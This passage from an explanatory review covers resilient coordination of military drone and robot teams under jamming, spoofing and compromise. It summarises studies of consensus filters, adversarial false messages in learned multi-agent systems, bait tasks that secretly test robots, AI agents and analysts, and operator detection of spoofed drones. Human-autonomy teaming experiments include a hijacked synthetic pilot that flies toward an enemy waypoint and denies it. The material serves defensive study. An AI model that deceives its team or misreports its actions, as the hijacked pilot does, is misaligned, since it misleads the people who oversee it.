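The method in the last row scored perfectly because every robot started with the same list of targets and positions, so they could all do the same calculation without sending any messages about it. In a contested setting, the robots' information would differ. Lott and Honary also ran complete missions, in which robots could miss reports that a target had already been visited. The same method then averaged 1.7 duplicate visits per mission across the conditions with message loss, compared with about 1.35 for the two best methods.

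Several conditions in these tests favored the robots. The grid had no obstacles, and the messages that prevented collisions always got through. Missions continued until the robots had visited every target, so none could be missed permanently. Other messages were lost by chance or because of distance, whereas an opponent might block the most important ones.

Jamming also changes which settings work best. In *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (2026), Lott and Honary varied how many future tasks a robot could hold when robots divided tasks by auction. With perfect links, robots that could hold twelve tasks travelled 19% less in total than robots that held one at a time, although the busiest robot travelled 46% further. When a quarter of the messages were lost, the best limit for total travel fell from twelve to two. With a limit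 of twelve, the robots then travelled 14% further in total than with a limit of two, and the longest route was 30% longer. Lott and Honary suggest that long bundles of tasks leave more outdated claims in place when corrections do not arrive. Settings that an army chooses in tests without jamming may therefore be wrong for combat.

### Agreement when a vehicle is compromised

A false message can direct the team's actions, whereas a lost one only withholds information. The basic auction doesn't check whether bids are accurate, so a compromised drone can win the bridge with a bid of 99 and then stay away, and no other drone will go there.

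Researchers have studied false messages most thoroughly in a simpler problem, where vehicles must agree on a number. Suppose the drones need a common estimate of how far along the road the trailers are. In ordinary consensus, each drone repeatedly replaces its estimate with an average of its own and those of its neighbours, the drones it can hear. A single drone that keeps sending the same false number can pull all the other estimates towards that number.

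LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues proposed a filter against false values from compromised drones in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*. The designer sets F, the maximum number of compromised neighbours each drone should be able to tolerate. Before averaging, each drone discards the F highest values above its own and the F lowest values below its own. If fewer than F values lie on one side, it discards all the values on that side.

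Take a drone that holds 11 and hears 10, 11, 12 and a false 50, with F set to 1:

- The plain average is (11 + 10 + 11 + 12 + 50) ÷ 5 = 18.8, which puts the trailers nearly 800 metres too far along the road.
- The filter discards 50 and 10. The average of what remains is (11 + 11 + 12) ÷ 3, or about 11.3.

The drone does not have to work out which neighbour is compromised. But it also discards the 10 from an honest neighbour, which is a drawback if that neighbour had the best view. A subtler false report of 12 instead of 50 would also have left the drone at about 11.3.

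In an earlier paper, *Consensus of Multi-Agent Networks in the Presence of Adversaries* (2012), the same researchers required such a method to make the uncompromised vehicles converge on one value without their values ever leaving the range in which they started. If those vehicles start with values between 10 and 12, for example, their values must stay between 10 and 12. LeBlanc and colleagues assumed a very capable opponent, whose compromised vehicles know the whole network, every other vehicle's value and each other's plans.

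The guarantee is only relative to the honest drones' starting values, so if a false satellite signal shifts every drone's measured position by 500 metres, the drones will agree closely on the wrong place. The guarantee also holds only if at most F vehicles are compromised, and an attack on a shared signal can compromise more than F at once.

### How many links the filter needs

LeBlanc and colleagues cite earlier results showing that F compromised vehicles can prevent agreement, whatever method the others use, if losing 2F or fewer vehicles could split the network. To tolerate one compromised vehicle, the network must therefore stay connected after losing any two. This is enough if the vehicles know the layout of the network, but the filter uses only what each vehicle receives from its neighbours, and it needs the network to meet a stricter condition.

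*Robustness of Complex Networks* (2012) shows why, using an example of two groups that discard each other's values. In a version with six drones, three hold the value 11 and three hold 14. Each drone hears the other two in its own group and one drone in the other group. With F set to 1, each drone discards the only value that differs from its own, so the groups never agree, even though no drone is compromised. The network still passes the earlier test, because an opponent would have to remove three drones to split it.

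A condition called r-robustness rules out such stalemates. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of vehicles in it, at least one group contains a vehicle that hears at least r vehicles outside that group. The main result, from *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion*, is that the filter works if the network is (2F + 1)-robust and no honest vehicle hears more than F compromised ones. This condition is sufficient, while the minimum is (F + 1)-robustness, according to *A Survey of Resilient Coordination for Cyber-Physical Systems Against Malicious Attacks* (2024). *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) reports that for any F there is a 2F-robust network in which the filter fails.

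Even when every vehicle hears every other, robustness cannot exceed half the number of vehicles, rounded up. This sets a minimum size for the group:

| Compromised neighbours to tolerate (F) | Robustness that guarantees agreement | Smallest possible group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 vehicles |
| 2 | 5 | 9 vehicles |
| 3 | 7 | 13 vehicles |

The sergeant's six drones can therefore be guaranteed to withstand at most one compromised neighbour, and only if each drone receives data from at least three others. Along a valley road, they may form a line in which each drone receives data only from the one ahead and the one behind. If one of these reports a higher value than the drone's own and the other a lower one, the filter discards both, and the drone gets no information from either. Jamming tends to leave a network in this shape because the longest links usually fail first.

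Movement makes it harder to keep the guarantee. In *Partial Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Graphs* (2025), the condition for full agreement has to hold at every moment. Checking it even once can take significant computing time for a large group, according to *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022). *Maintaining Strong r-Robustness in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Networks using Control Barrier Functions* (2024) aims instead to steer the robots so that they never lose the links they need. For the sergeant, this would mean keeping the drones close together and searching less of the valley.

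### Learned coordination

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, software agents learn to divide work by practising a task together in simulation, rather than following rules written by designers. They receive a shared reward and learn both how to act and what to send each other. Their messages are usually lists of numbers that only the trained software can interpret, so an operator cannot read them as they could a bid of 9 for the bridge.

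Training can unintentionally produce a fragile communication network. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, counted the messages in one learned system and found that 30% of the channels carried nearly 70% of the traffic. An opponent who blocked those channels would do far more damage than one who blocked channels at random. Ma and colleagues trained a second program to find and cut the most important channels, then retrained the team against it. The team learned to spread its messages more evenly and withstood attacks better than teams trained by two other methods.

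Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction*, tested the effects of lost and false messages in the video game StarCraft II. In one scenario, six trained units, each able to see only its surroundings, fought a computer-controlled army. They won 57.9% of battles with perfect links. When 90% of messages were lost and the software left them out, they won 13.5%. Reusing each teammate's last message raised this only to 16.5%, and in some other scenarios it did worse than leaving the lost message out.

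Hu and colleagues gave each unit a module that predicts missing messages from earlier ones, which brought the win rate back to 52.5%. They then inserted three types of false messages. Repeating a teammate's old messages did the least harm, and changing parts of a message at random did more. Changes calculated to push the receiving unit as far as possible from its original decision did the most harm, cutting the win rate significantly even when they affected only a tenth of messages. This is an extreme case because it assumes the opponent knew the receiving unit's internal workings.

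A checking program that compared each message with the predicted one, and with messages from other teammates, restored the team's performance. It kept working when the researchers raised the rate of false messages above the rates used in training, and when they took over whole units. But they trained a separate checker for each type of false message and tested it on that type, whereas a real team would not know in advance which type an enemy would use. Mild random changes to messages sometimes improved the win rate, because the simulation delivered every altered message while losing 90% of the honest ones, and a partly correct message was better than none.

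Other researchers look for the compromised agent instead of the false message. Murimi (2026), in *BARD-MARL*, did this for software that controls traffic signals, using records of each agent's behavior and how much weight the others gave it. With 100 agents, 10 of them compromised, the method gave a compromised agent a higher suspicion score than an honest one in about 98% of comparisons, for two types of attack. With 25 agents and a different attack, the figure was 84%. Murimi separates detection from mitigation, and a team that finds its compromised drone still has to replace the drone's reports and redo its work. *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (2026) instead replaces the learned messages with symbolic ones designed to resist interference and be readable.

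### Bait tasks for vehicles, software and people

The filter and the checkers compare team members with one another, but a team can also test a member on a task whose answer is already known. *DASH* (Wan, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) simulates a surveillance team that does this. Ground robots photograph objects, an AI agent classifies them, and a human analyst helps when the AI is unsure. A command centre, which the researchers assume is secure, assigns the work and mixes in "bait tasks" that look ordinary. For these, it sends a robot to photograph an object planted in advance, gives the AI a false detection, or shows the analyst a picture that others have already checked.

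The command centre keeps a trust score for every member, based on how often its results match the team's. A score below 0.3 triggers a bait task. A member that passes gets full trust again. If a robot fails, the centre reinstalls its software, which takes it out of action for two time steps. Retraining an AI agent takes three time steps and replacing an analyst takes five. Spare robots, AI agents and analysts fill the gaps. The members also pool what they know about tasks and teammates in a shared mental model.

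Wan and colleagues assumed that an attack succeeds 30% of the time against a robot, 10% against the AI and 5% against the analyst. They ran each of four designs through 200 consecutive missions and repeated this 100 times. The full system did best, followed by a version with the shared record and the repairs but no bait tasks. The version without the shared record did much worse, and the one with no defences did worst.

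The paper gives inconsistent success rates for the full system under the heaviest attack: about 80% in the abstract, 70% in the results and 60% in the conclusion. The undefended team succeeded in less than 10% of missions. In a separate test with moderately frequent attacks and very vulnerable members, the full system succeeded in over 80% of missions and the version without bait tasks in about 60%. This gap of roughly 20 percentage points better measures what bait tasks add, because the comparison with the undefended team also includes the benefits of sharing information and making repairs.

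It is not obvious why bait tasks would help so much. Both versions act at the same trust score, one by setting a bait task and the other by starting repairs at once. A test at that point can spare an honest member a needless repair, but it cannot catch a compromised member any sooner. The analysts' periodic tests might catch one sooner, though the paper does not separate their effect. The published trust formula also reacts slowly. A member whose score has just been reset has to disagree with the team about 23 times in a row to trigger a bait task. A member that is wrong half the time would reach that point after about 530 tasks.

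Wan and colleagues conclude that the full system adds 20–30% to running costs, but their results show an increase of about 50% over the undefended team when members are most vulnerable. Bait tasks for analysts had the highest cost because the simulation sets the cost of a human check at ten times that of an AI check. These costs are in model units and leave out the effect on a person who learns that some of the work is a secret test, which the researchers list among the ethical questions to explore.

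The study was a simulation, with no real people or vehicles. The simulated analyst mainly supplies classifications and has a 5% chance of being compromised by an attack, but it does not get tired or suspicious. The AI was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs with no categories for people or trees, which were two of the five types of object it was supposed to find. The attackers did not adapt to the bait tasks, but Wan and colleagues plan to add attackers that do and to run trials with real robots and operators.

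### What a person can add

The sergeant may know things that no drone can measure. A scout on foot may have seen the trailers, or a mechanic may remember that an unauthorized person had one of the drones overnight. The sergeant may also have a voice radio that still works when the drones' links do not, and could use it to tell B and C that A has crashed and to cancel A's claim to the bridge. This would avoid both the gap and the duplicate visit. Someone also has to choose F by guessing how many drones the enemy could compromise.

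However, a system built to resist false reports will also resist a true correction. Suppose a spoofed satellite signal has led all six drones to put the trailers at about 11, and the scout reports that they are at 14. If the sergeant enters 14 as one more report, the filter discards it just as it discarded the false 50, so the correction needs a special status. *Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus to Arbitrary Reference Values* (2018) shows when a few leaders can bring a filtering network to a value they choose. If the drones cannot tell leaders from followers and must tolerate one compromised neighbour, the standard guarantee requires at least three leaders, so the sergeant would have to send the correction through at least three vehicles.

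A designer could instead have the drones accept any message from the sergeant's terminal. This is quicker, but it gives the terminal the same weakness as a central dispatcher, because an enemy who captured it could mislead the whole team with false corrections. It also depends on the sergeant distrusting the right drone, and operators do not always notice when a vehicle has been fed false data.

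## Laboratory tests of whether operators notice a deceived vehicle

A drone's camera shows the ground below it even when false satellite signals cause the map to show the drone in the wrong place. An operator who compares the picture with the map can therefore catch an error that the navigation software has not detected. Researchers at Duke University measured how well people do this in a simulator, and other researchers have studied what makes an operator suspect an attack.

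### Errors that software may miss

Crude spoofing makes a drone's reported position jump, which software can detect fairly easily. A careful attacker adds small errors instead. Satellite positions are normally a few metres off, so most defences for single drones ignore offsets of up to 10 metres, according to *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026). Motion sensors give the drone a second estimate of its position, but that estimate drifts and the software uses satellite positions to correct it, so a slow false drift can look like one more correction. At half a metre per second, it would put a drone 300 metres off after ten minutes. RNL (2026), a radionavigation laboratory at the University of Texas, describes a demonstration in which its researchers subtly led a superyacht a mile off course.

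Detectors have improved. In a bench test in *Detection-Aware Delayed Multi-Sensor Fusion for UAV GNSS Spoofing Mitigation*, researchers fed a stationary drone a false position that drifted by half a metre per second. Their software added up small discrepancies over time and raised the alarm about nine seconds after the drift began, when the false position had moved less than five metres. However, *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) still describes stealthy spoofing as difficult to detect.

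### The Duke experiments

The Duke University simulator, RESCHU-SA, shows a drone's reported position on a map and the view from its actual position on video. Thirty-six people aged 19 to 34 each completed two 18-minute missions after a tutorial and a practice session. Their main job was to count road intersections in the video whenever a drone reached a target. They also had to steer the drones around hazards that appeared and disappeared.

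In each simulated attack, the drone turned at least 30 degrees off course, and a warning appeared 10 to 20 seconds later. Almost half of all warnings were false, so the participant had to compare the video with the map and decide whether to let the drone continue or to take control and send it home.

| | Low workload | High workload |
|---|---|---|
| Drones | 3 | 6 |
| Targets | 6 | 9 |
| Warnings | 6 | 9 |
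| False warnings among them | 3 | 4 |
| Average damage score from hazards | 9.6 | 31.4 |

Participants made the right decision on 78% of the real attacks and 84% of the false warnings, compared with about half if they had guessed. In 65% of the sessions, they got more than 80% of their decisions right, which means they made at most one mistake, since each session had only six or nine warnings. Twelve of the 36 participants, or a third, lost at least one drone through a wrong decision. The researchers report this as 17% because they divide the twelve by the 72 sessions.

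The heavier workload had no significant effect on how often participants judged the warnings correctly, but it roughly tripled the damage from hazards. Participants who took longer over their checks were right less often. This may be because hard cases take longer, so it does not show that operators should hurry.

Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, in *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, sorted 641 location checks from the experiment by what the participant had compared:

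| Feature | Share of checks | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Road patterns | 59.3% | 15.0% |
| Terrain, such as a change from land to water | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Landmarks, such as an unusual building | 17.0% | 19.3% |

Road patterns may look like the best choice only because participants, who picked the feature themselves, used roads mainly where the roads were distinctive. Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, analysed the order of participants' actions and identified two dominant strategies. The strategies did not differ significantly in how often participants detected attacks correctly.

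The experiment shows that people with little training can check a warning while doing another job. It did not test whether they would notice a deceived drone unprompted, because the warning indicated which drone to look at and when. The simulated attacks also caused sharp turns, although the main reason to involve an operator is that software may miss slow drifts.

### Planning the route and the checks as a game

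An operator can't keep comparing every picture with the map. The sergeant is already busy 40% of the time with six drones under a play. Spending 30 seconds checking each drone's position once every ten minutes would add another 30%, bringing the total to the 70% level beyond which performance tends to drop.

Elfar and colleagues therefore wrote software that chooses where a drone flies and when to check it, so that a few checks over easily recognisable places are as effective as possible. They treat the mission as a game on a grid. One player is the drone together with the software that advises the operator, and the other is the attacker. Each check succeeds with some probability.

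If the drone tries to fly north, the attacker can let it or can divert it to the north-east or north-west. The model assumes that other software would detect any larger diversion. After one attempt to fly north, the drone could be in any of three squares, and after six, in any of 13.

Ordinary game-solving software assumes that both players can see the whole board. It would produce plans such as "if the attacker has pushed the drone east, turn west", which are useless because the drone has no way of knowing that it has gone east. The researchers got round this by delaying the attacker's moves:

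1. The drone makes several moves, and the model saves them in a list. The operator then checks the drone's position.
2. Only now does the model work through the attacker's possible replies to each saved move, which gives all the squares where the drone could really be.
3. For each of these squares, the model estimates how likely the operator is to judge correctly whether the drone is where the map puts it.
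4. If the check succeeds, the model corrects the drone's position on the map and a new game starts from there. If the check fails, the model discards the attacker's moves, and the drone flies on or the operator tries again.

The delay doesn't give the drone an unfair advantage, because the drone could not have reacted to hidden moves anyway. Elfar, Wang and Pajic (2019), in *Security-Aware Synthesis Using Delayed-Action Games*, proved that every game with hidden moves of this kind has a delayed game that simulates it.

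For the third step, the researchers asked people to rate how similar the two places in each of 100 pairs looked, then trained a program to predict the ratings from terrain, roads and landmarks. They assumed that an operator would rarely confuse two places that people rated as very different. The estimates are therefore based on similarity ratings, not on the success rates in the 641 checks.

The software tries different numbers of moves before the next check and, for each, looks for a route that keeps the drone out of hazards and gives the operator the best chance of a correct check. Waiting longer usually brings the drone closer to its target but increases the number of places it could be. On a ten-by-ten grid, checking after six moves was a good compromise for the first stage. The detour was fairly small, and the chance of a correct check was almost as high as after seven or eight moves.

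To account for workload, the plan limits the number of checks the operator can make in the whole mission. On the larger map, the operator needed more than four checks for the plan to guarantee any chance of reaching the target against the worst possible attack. On the 8-by-8 map in the other paper, three checks were enough, and the chance of success ranged from 33.7% to 94.4%, depending on what the attacker did.

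These guarantees depend on the model's assumptions. The model leaves out the operator's skill and current workload, and it assumes that a second look at the same place is just as likely to succeed as the first. If two stretches of farmland look alike, a second look may well repeat the mistake. The model also assumes that the attacker leaves the drone alone at the start, because otherwise the drone might never reach its target. Planning for the worst attack is also cautious, and in some missions it would leave no acceptable route. Planning can also be slow. On the larger map, building and solving the first stage took less than three seconds when the check came after three moves, but about an hour and a half when it came after eight.

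To evaluate the plans, Elfar and colleagues showed people a picture of the target beside pictures of two other places where an attacked drone could end up. One place was reachable only from the shortest route and the other only from the route the software rated safest. Participants chose the place they were less likely to confuse with the target. One group more often chose the place reachable from the safest route, as the researchers had hoped. The other group showed no clear preference and said they had too little time to look at both pictures. The researchers say the result needs further investigation. The test covered only the choice of places, so it doesn't show whether operators who followed the software's advice would lose fewer drones.

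### Why most reported attacks could be false

How often a reported attack is real depends on both operators' error rates and how common attacks are. For example, suppose operators make 1,000 checks, 2% of which involve an attack. They miss 15% of the attacks and wrongly report an attack in 15% of the other checks.

| | Operator reports an attack | Operator reports no attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
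| Real attack | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| No attack | 147 | 833 | 980 |
| Total | 164 | 836 | 1,000 |

Only 17 of the 164 reported attacks, about one in ten, are real. If the operators sent home every drone they thought was under attack, as the Duke participants did, they would lose the use of 147 sound drones to catch 17 deceived ones. An "all clear" is much more reliable in this example, since only three of 836 are wrong.

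The Duke participants did not face this problem because more than half of their warnings were real. With their error rates, about 85% of the drones they judged to be under attack were. If only 2% of their checks had involved an attack, the same error rates would have made about 9% of those judgments correct.

A second check would help. If someone else examined the 164 drones and made mistakes at the same rate, about 36 reports would remain, 14 of them real, but two or three more attacks would be missed. This assumes that the second person's mistakes are independent of the first's, which is unlikely if the picture is ambiguous.

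The 2% figure would be far too low in some places. Aviation Week's *Spoofing* quotes an estimate from long-haul airlines that almost all flights from Europe to the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region encounter satellite signal interference, though not all of it is spoofing. If half of the checks involved an attack, 85% of reported attacks would be real, but 15% of all-clear reports would be wrong. An operator who moves from a quiet area to a heavily attacked one should therefore interpret the same doubtful picture differently.

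### Suspicion with and without a warning

Participants in the Duke experiment knew that attacks were coming. Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019) point out in *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* that military operators usually learn to trust their equipment. They tested 32 air force officers in eight scenarios with an unmanned ground vehicle. A program called the Sentinel warned of cyberattacks, but in some scenarios it missed an attack or gave a false alarm.

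Missed attacks were much harder for these officers to handle than false alarms. After a false alarm, 95.3% of their responses were highly desirable. When the Sentinel missed an attack, the officers became more suspicious and looked for more information, but they took longer to respond and their decisions varied widely. The researchers classed 21.9% of these responses as relying too much on the system and another 17.2% as less desirable for other reasons. The officers saw only a few false alarms, though, and an operator who gets nine for every real attack may stop investigating them.

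The Sentinel's warnings did not make officers suspicious by themselves. Gay's earlier dissertation, *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, suggests that a warning makes operators look more widely for information, and that what they find may make them suspicious. A warning is therefore of little use if the operator has no independent source, such as a camera picture, to compare it with.

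In the 2019 results, operators who were more suspicious tended to perform worse on a measure that combined the quality and speed of their responses. Suspicion may not have caused the worse performance, because the hardest scenarios could have caused both. The link with speed is also unclear, since Gay's dissertation reports that higher suspicion went with shorter response times.

A follow-up project, *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2020), studied recovery after an attack. Drone pilots on a simulated surveillance mission chose between recovery options that differed in quality and in how long they took. The hypothesis was that pilots and the Sentinel together would choose better than either alone. A gap between simulated and real missions may be unavoidable, according to the project's report.

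*GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (Durieux, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) tested responses without any warnings, though its participants were pilots in a cockpit rather than drone operators. Thirty student pilots flew three short flights with false navigation data. In the first, the false data led towards the wrong airport, although a map on a second screen still showed the aircraft's true position. The pilots took an average of 46.7 seconds to respond, with the most experienced group averaging 42 seconds and the beginners 52.

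All the pilots appeared to assume at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. They spent about 71% of their viewing time on the displays with the main flight data, and those who looked at these displays more tended to take longer to detect the problem. But in two of the three flights, Durieux and colleagues also falsified the airspeed, which light aircraft normally measure from air pressure and not from satellites, so blaming an instrument was a reasonable first guess in those flights. They also left out air traffic control and backup systems, either of which might have helped the pilots.

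This suggests that noticing a problem is only part of the sergeant's task. A sergeant who thinks a drone has a faulty compass might restart it and send it straight back to work while the enemy continues to mislead it.

### Letting software compare the pictures

Software can now do much of the comparison that the Duke participants did by eye. *SatFix* (2026) estimates a drone's position and heading from a single slanted picture and a satellite image of the area. *NGPS* (2026) matches pictures from a downward-facing camera to satellite images once or twice a second, for drones flying at about 60 to 150 metres or higher. No operator could check six drones that often. Armies that have to fly without satellite navigation, as in Ukraine, have another reason to want such software.

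Matching pictures to a map also helps when false signals shift a whole swarm together, so that the drones agree on the wrong place. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) calls this kind of attack a structural blind spot and proposes defences that use an absolute reference, which a satellite image can provide.

The software also has limits. *SatFix* needs the drone's approximate location. *DECO* (2026) explains that a slanted picture taken at low altitude may show mostly walls and the sides of objects, which do not appear in a satellite image taken from above. Altitude also changes how much ground fits into the picture. In *Altitude-Adaptive UAV-to-Map Image Matching for Aerial Geo-Localization* (2026), estimating the drone's altitude and rescaling the picture raised the share of correct first matches by an average of 51 percentage points. However, any match within 100 metres counted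 as correct, which is too coarse to reveal a small drift.

Frequent checks also bring back the problem of false alarms. A program that checked each drone once a second and was wrong 1% of the time would raise 36 false alarms an hour per drone, so it would have to wait for several disagreements before alerting the operator.

Software can also monitor what a vehicle accomplishes. Francos, Garces and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems*, simulated a taxi fleet in which some vehicles gave false positions to attract passengers and then never picked them up. Position data alone often did not expose these vehicles when their false positions were close to the true ones, so the researchers' monitor also counted successful pickups and expired requests. Removing the vehicles it flagged restored stable service. A sergeant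 could apply the same idea to a drone that keeps claiming stretches of road but never sends back a useful picture. This would work less well against a drone that does its job properly in the wrong place.

The Duke error rates are unlikely to apply directly to the sergeant's valley. The simulated video was clear and in daylight, and the map had distinctive roads and buildings. The valley has only one road, which makes the most popular strategy much less useful, and smoke, darkness or a broken video link would make any comparison harder. Trained soldiers might do better than the participants, who had only a short practice session. But the participants knew that the video was genuine. An enemy who could alter both the video and the reported position would defeat the operator and the matching software, and a hijacked teammate that can hold a conversation might give the operator a false explanation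 for any discrepancy.

A sensible system would use software to compare every picture with the map and refer only the doubtful ones to the operator. The Duke participants judged easy and hard cases together, but an operator using good software would see mainly hard ones, such as a village that shelling has changed since the satellite photographed it. Error rates could then be higher than 15% to 20%. To find out, researchers would have to give operators the cases that the software cannot settle, including slow drifts, and include enough drones that are not being deceived to make attacks as rare as they are in service.

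## Laboratory tests of teams whose machine member fails or is hijacked

The Duke participants compared a drone's reported position with its camera picture but did not exchange messages with the drone. A machine teammate that communicates in words can also misunderstand people, keep asking for the same information or, after a hijacking, send false reassurance. Researchers at Arizona State University have studied how people cope with such a teammate in a simulator where a crew of three flies one drone.

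### One aircraft and a crew of three

The simulator imitates the ground station of the Predator, a large American military drone. The crew has to photograph ground targets, usually 11 to 13 in a 40-minute mission. The navigator plans the route, the pilot flies the drone and the photographer works the camera. They communicate only by text. For each target, the navigator sends the pilot the location and the limits on speed and altitude. The pilot and photographer agree on a speed and altitude that suit the camera settings, and the photographer then reports whether the picture is good. In most of the experiments the pilot is "synthetic", meaning it is a computer program or the researchers have told the others it is.

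The simulator has only one aircraft, so it cannot be used to measure how many vehicles a person can supervise. Its lessons on teamwork are still relevant to groups of vehicles, because no crew member has all the information, and because the navigator and photographer depend on a machine that they can influence only through messages. The sergeant is in much the same position with six drones that divide up a road by themselves. The sergeant also has less attention for each drone than two people have for one aircraft, and could easily miss a failure that they miss.

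Researchers call it "pushing" when crew members send information before anyone asks, and "pulling" when they ask for it. Pushing can save a lot of time. *Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Cooke, 2019) includes sample messages in which a synthetic pilot asks for the next waypoint and the navigator takes 140 seconds to send it. The ratio of pushes to pulls is a rough measure of how well crew members anticipate one another's needs.

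### A person whom the crew took for a machine

Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2019), in *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, summarise three experiments. The first had 20 three-person teams, each of which flew five missions. In ten teams, the researchers told the navigator and photographer that the pilot was a machine. The pilot was actually the third participant, who did not know about the deception and could write freely.

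The teams that believed they had a machine pilot liked it more, gave it more suggestions and reported a lower workload. But they planned ahead less and photographed targets less efficiently. The efficiency score starts at 1,000 for each target and drops by one point for every second the aircraft spends near it, and by another 200 for a bad or missed picture.

The researchers conclude that merely believing the pilot was not human made planning harder, but the groups also differed in whether teammates had seen the pilot. In the other ten teams, all three members signed their consent forms together, while the supposed machine stayed out of sight even during breaks. People who have met may plan together more readily. A fairer comparison would have hidden the pilot from both groups and told one group that the pilot was human.

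### A program, a novice and an expert

The second experiment had 30 teams, ten with each of three kinds of pilot. The first was a real program built with ACT-R, a framework for simulating human thought. It contained 2,459 rules and nearly 58,000 items of memory, according to Cooke. It could fly the aircraft and hold a limited conversation, but it could not understand ambiguous messages, which sometimes made it malfunction. The second was a novice participant. The third was a trained experimenter who followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right time.

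| | Program | Novice | Trained experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall performance | About equal to novice | About equal to program | Best |
| Efficiency at targets | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
| Overcoming unexpected problems | About equal to novice | About equal to program | Best |
| Main way the team shared information | Pulling | Pushing | Pushing |

The program could request what it needed for its own job but did not anticipate what its teammates needed. Its teams asked for information more often than they volunteered it, and they handled targets less efficiently over time. The experimenter's good habits also spread to the others. Researchers call it entrainment when one member's way of communicating changes the whole team's.

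The program matched the novices on overall performance, and its main weakness was a lack of anticipation, which a designer could try to correct. These results therefore do not show that a machine must make a poor teammate. The script alone does not explain the experimenter's results, because the experimenter also knew the task far better than a novice did.

### How repetitive a good team is

To see whether teams fell into a routine, the researchers recorded which of the three members sent at least one message in each minute, then looked for minutes with the same pattern. Their score, determinism, is the share of these recurrences that belong to longer repeated sequences. The score would be high if, at every target, the navigator wrote in one minute, the pilot in the next and the photographer in the third, and low if the same patterns came back but a different one followed each time.

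In the second experiment, an example team with the program scored 52%, one with the experimenter 47% and one with a novice 34%. Demir, McNeese and Cooke describe these teams as rigid, moderately stable and unstable, respectively, and conclude that moderate stability is best. A moderately stable team has enough routine to work quickly but can still change its behaviour when something goes wrong.

The idea is plausible, but the moderately stable teams were also the ones with an expert pilot, whose expertise could have produced both the stability and the good results. A second measure in Cooke's slides tests whether small disturbances to a team's coordination grow or die away. On that measure, the program's teams were again the most stable, but the experimenter's teams did not differ from the novices'.

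The score also does not depend on the content of the messages, and it counts silence as a pattern. In the program's example team, high scores tended to come from periods when nobody was writing. A commander could not tell from a high score whether the team had a good routine or had stopped communicating.

### Display failures, a faulty pilot and a hijacking

The third experiment tested how teams performed when things went wrong. An experimenter posed as the synthetic pilot and copied the limited language of the earlier program. This Wizard of Oz method let the researchers make the pilot fail in the same way at the same point for every team. Each team flew ten missions over two sessions, held a week or two apart. The number of teams is 20 in the 2019 summary but 22 in later papers on the experiment. The table gives the success rates Cooke reports for 22 teams.

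| Failure | What went wrong | What the crew had to do | Share overcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display failure | The pilot or photographer lost flight data from the screen | Get the data from a teammate and take a good picture | 65% |
| Faulty pilot | The pilot misunderstood messages or left a target too early | Repeat the correct information or send the pilot back | 64% |
| Hijacking | The pilot flew towards an enemy waypoint and denied it | Report the problem to an intelligence contact | 41% |

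Only about nine of the 22 teams overcame the hijacking, even though they had been given a hint that a real enemy would not provide. *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2019) explains that during training the researchers pointed out to the navigator the waypoint that the hijacked aircraft would head for, and told the navigator to raise the alarm if the aircraft headed there.

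Fatigue or a heavy workload may explain some of the misses, because the attack came in the last ten minutes of the last mission, which had more targets than the others and came at the end of a seven-hour session. Each team faced only one hijacking, so the experiment cannot show whether crews would learn to recognise the next one. The success rate does not count false alarms, so a crew that reported every odd manoeuvre as a hijacking would have scored perfectly.

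Over the ten missions, crews got better at overcoming display failures and worse at overcoming the pilot's faults. Demir, McNeese and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, suggest why a faulty pilot might be harder to deal with. Odd behaviour takes longer to recognise than a blank display, which soon prompts somebody to ask for the missing data. People may also trust the pilot too much and themselves too little, so they let the problem continue. These reasons would all apply even more to a hijacked pilot that reports that nothing is wrong.

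The 2019 summary compares two teams in the final mission. In the better one, all three members sent more messages during each failure, and the team overcame every failure, including the hijacking. In the other, the navigator sent nothing while the pilot was malfunctioning, and the photographer may not have noticed the hijacking. The summary calls the better team's communication "more rigid", but its repetition score was lower (48% against 54%), which means less rigid by the researchers' own definition. *The Complex Dynamics of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2018), which also compares one strong and one weak team, describes the stronger one as more flexible. "More rigid" therefore looks like a mistake, though two teams are too few to establish whether better teams communicate more or less rigidly.

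The participants in all three experiments were students, and those in the third had about an hour of training. Professional crews would know their aircraft better and might notice a strange course sooner. They might also trust the pilot more and so believe its denial.

### How quickly teams adapt

In *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, Grimm, Gorman and colleagues (2023) studied how teams deal with a failure while it is happening, which success rates do not show. They analysed second-by-second records of the aircraft, the controls and the messages from the third experiment and a later one with 30 teams, and measured how varied each team's activity was within a moving two-minute window. Activity usually became more varied during a failure, as the crew tried something new. The researchers measured how long this change took to begin, peak and end.

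There were signs that the better teams changed their activity sooner than the weaker ones, though not by a larger amount. In the later experiment, teams whose activity peaked earlier in the hijacking were more likely to overcome it. The correlation between the time of the peak and success was −0.40, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. But a team that spots an attack early will also react early, so the timing may only reflect which teams noticed the attack.

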